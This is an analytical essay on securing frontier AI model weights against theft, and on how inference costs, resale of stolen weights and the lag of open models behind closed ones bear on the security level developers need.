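Anthropic expects its current measures to keep its models highly protected against most attackers, though it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness. The 2025 commentary on load-bearing safeguards objected that Anthropic's standard left out insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic now aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026, it thought its models might be able to automate research as soon as early 2027. According to Zinner, it decided in November that it had already met its threshold for automated research, at least seven months before the July 2027 target.

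OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and during development if a model reaches Critical capability. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's security controls follow general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These standards cover security practices but don't show which class of attacker a company could stop.

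Outside estimates of developers' security have risen somewhat. In *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3 in 2026, which would not protect them from states. It also describes a reported breach in April, in which an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Unauthorized use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the breach suggests that even an estimate of SL3 may be too high.

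### Why counting cost rarely lowers the level

The argument for considering inference cost is that weak thieves can't make use of a model that is too expensive for them to run, so a developer can concentrate on stopping strong ones. Suppose a harm requires 100,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A criminal group with $200,000 a month could run at most about 240 copies. The developer could then shift some of its security budget from defending against criminals to defending against states.

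RAND's SL3 combines measures against insiders with measures against outside hackers, and the two sets only partly overlap. A developer that could rule out one of these groups might save some money by skipping some of the measures.

However, the levels are cumulative, so the developer's strongest relevant attacker determines the level:

required level = level that stops the strongest attacker able to cause the harm

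Ruling out criminals lowers the required security level only if no state remains on the list of attackers. Inference cost rules out the poorest attackers first, and moderate security would stop most of them anyway. The states most able to defeat SL4 also tend to have the most chips. China, for example, could run 4 to 22 million copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Insiders are the main exception. A disgruntled employee may be able to get past defenses that would stop a criminal group, yet have no chips to run the model on. Inference cost would protect the developer if the employee had to run the model personally, but the employee could instead give or sell the weights to someone else.

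### Passing the weights on or keeping them

Banerjee suggests that some states might pay more than $100 million for a stolen frontier model. RAND's budget for an OC3 theft is at most $1 million, so the sale could bring in a hundred times the cost of the theft. Banerjee doubts the weights would be worth this much, because open models may be only a few months behind and a buyer without many chips couldn't compete with the developer for customers. A thief might also publish the weights for ideological reasons, letting anyone with suitable chips run them.

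A thief could sell or publish stolen weights, so a developer should consider the computing power of anyone who might end up with them, not just the thief's. This removes most of the reason to leave attackers with little computing power out of the threat model, unless they would struggle to find a buyer and don't want to publish the weights.

A thief can also wait. NVIDIA's 1.6 TB version of Kimi K3 fits on one large hard disk, and the file doesn't get worse with age. Better security next year can't undo a theft this year, so the developer has to consider how cheap the model will become while its weights are still useful:

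copies later = copies now × gᵀ

Here g is the factor by which the cost of running the same weights falls each year, about 2.5 by the earlier estimate, and T is the number of years until an open model can do the same work. The table applies this to the criminal group, which can run 3,000 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lower rental price.

| Time until an open model catches up | Copies the group can run by then |
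|---|---|
| 4 months | 4,100 |
| 1 year | 7,500 |
| 3 years | 47,000 |

Waiting gains the thief little if open models catch up in months, but a great deal if they take years.

### How quickly open models catch up

RAND left published models out of its analysis because securing one copy has no value when anyone can download the model. Stolen weights similarly lose their value once an open model can do the same work.

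Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For instance, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score.

The four-month figure may understate the gap. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

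If the gap really is four months, many thieves would do better to wait for an open model. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a one-year gap, theft gave no advantage to someone who could afford less than about a fifth of a task's current cost, because a public model would become affordable first. With a four-month gap, that cutoff rises to about 60%. An attacker who can pay half the task's cost today, for example, would be able to afford a public model sooner than the stolen one.

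But the average gap may not hold for each dangerous ability. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that open-weight models typically scored between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models on simulated weapons-development and intelligence tasks, though many still had worrying abilities. A developer of open models might also leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, which would lengthen the gap in that subject.

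Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a stronger model, Model 2, that it doesn't intend to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives two measures of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, the best model Anthropic had released by then. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Someone who stole Model 2 to speed up AI research might therefore gain a lead of much more than a month.

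A short gap also doesn't justify relaxing security after four months, because by then the developer will probably have a newer model with weights worth stealing.

### Two harms and three attackers

How inference cost affects the required security level depends on the harm. In the first example below, a stolen model helps a group without expert knowledge make a known biological weapon. The example uses the same invented figures as before, in which the model's advice has a 1% chance of turning a failed attack into one that kills 10,000 people. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from this advice, so the table puts the added harm near zero for such a state.

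The second example is a very large automated research program that needs 100,000 copies (also an invented figure) of a model the size of Kimi K3. The table shows how much of this fleet each attacker could run if the criminal group (RAND's class OC3) has $200,000 a month, the mid-sized state (OC4) has $27 million a month, and the top cyber power (OC5) has all of China's AI chips.

The figures for two years from now are based on the assumptions that running costs fall by a factor of 2.5 each year, the attackers keep moving to newer chips, and no open model catches up.

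| Harm and attacker | Harm now | Harm in two years | Level from ability alone | Level with cost counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon advice: criminal group | 100 expected deaths | 100 expected deaths | SL3 | SL3 |
| Weapon advice: mid-sized state | near zero | near zero | none | none |
| Weapon advice: top cyber power | near zero | near zero | none | none |
| Large fleet: criminal group | 0.1–0.2% of the fleet | 0.6–1.5% | SL3 | **none** |
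| Large fleet: mid-sized state | 2–32% of the fleet | 13–200% | SL4 | **none now, perhaps SL4 in two years** |
| Large fleet: top cyber power | 3–17 times the fleet | 19–110 times | SL5 | SL5 |

Counting inference cost changes the two entries in bold, but the highest level is still SL3 for weapon advice and SL5 for the large fleet.

Even those two changes depend on assumptions that may not hold. If the criminal group could sell the weights to the top cyber power, the developer would again need SL3 against the group. The mid-sized state's entry depends on the size of the model. With a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes much less compute to run, the state could already run up to 410,000 copies, four times the number the program needs.

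The entry also depends on how long the weights stay useful. The mid-sized state could run the larger model's full fleet after about 15 months at the high estimate, or after more than four years at the low estimate. Cost protects the developer from this state if open models catch up in four months, but it might not if the model has a research ability that open models lack for two years.

In the table, SL4 stops a state that can't yet run the large fleet and fails against a power that can, but it should still make theft harder for that power. RAND's classes describe operations rather than countries, and the leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. SL4 should therefore stop most of a top power's ordinary attempts and force it to use one of its few top-priority operations to get the weights.

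### What high security costs

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing methods. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

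This partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question of whether a developer could keep running models at SL5 at all. It seems a developer could, for some uses. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and trial projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many other uses.

Freezing a secure center's software could also make inference more expensive. If the center missed six months of improvements like those NVIDIA made for DeepSeek R1, it would need 2.7 times as many chips as an up-to-date center to produce the same output. The difference would be smaller for a model whose software was already well tuned.

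Protecting research is harder than protecting a finished model, because researchers constantly change their code. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, with zones inside it for the systems that handle the weights. Each zone would have to be in a single building, and staff would have to test and sign all code before it could run there. Strict limits on outgoing data might prevent a developer from training one model across several sites. AI systems could still run experiments elsewhere on the closed network, so not all research would have to follow the strictest rules.

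Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought a developer could restrict the output of systems that hold weights without much harm to normal use, while others expected severe harm and little benefit. The experts also disagreed about whether to limit access to a few dozen employees at most, which some considered unnecessary or impossible.

Anthropic has started to measure how much productivity it loses to security measures. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it was running real workloads in prototype isolated environments it had built, and it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. OpenAI has also accepted some delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened network access and permissions across its research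 systems while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

Even a modest slowdown would matter to a developer with a short lead. If stronger security slowed research by 10% (an invented figure), the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress over a year, nearly a third of the four-month average lead over open models. A theft could hurt the developer more, but the company can't know in advance whether one will happen, and much of the harm might fall on other people.

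Inference cost also affects how much a developer must spend to run a model securely. If one server of eight B300s runs about 30 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, a fleet of 100,000 copies needs about 27,000 chips. At the lower rental price, these would cost $83 million a month before any extra spending on security. A small team that only needs expert advice from the model could use a single secure server. The developer wants to run many copies for the same reason a thief does, so the models that most need SL5 may also need the largest secure facilities.

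These facilities take years to plan. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that adding security to a finished data center is harder and more expensive than including it from the start, and that some features can't be added later.

A developer must decide whether to build for SL5 before it knows how large its future models will be or what they will cost to run. An estimate of inference cost is more useful later, when the developer has a limited number of secure chips and must decide which models to put on them first.
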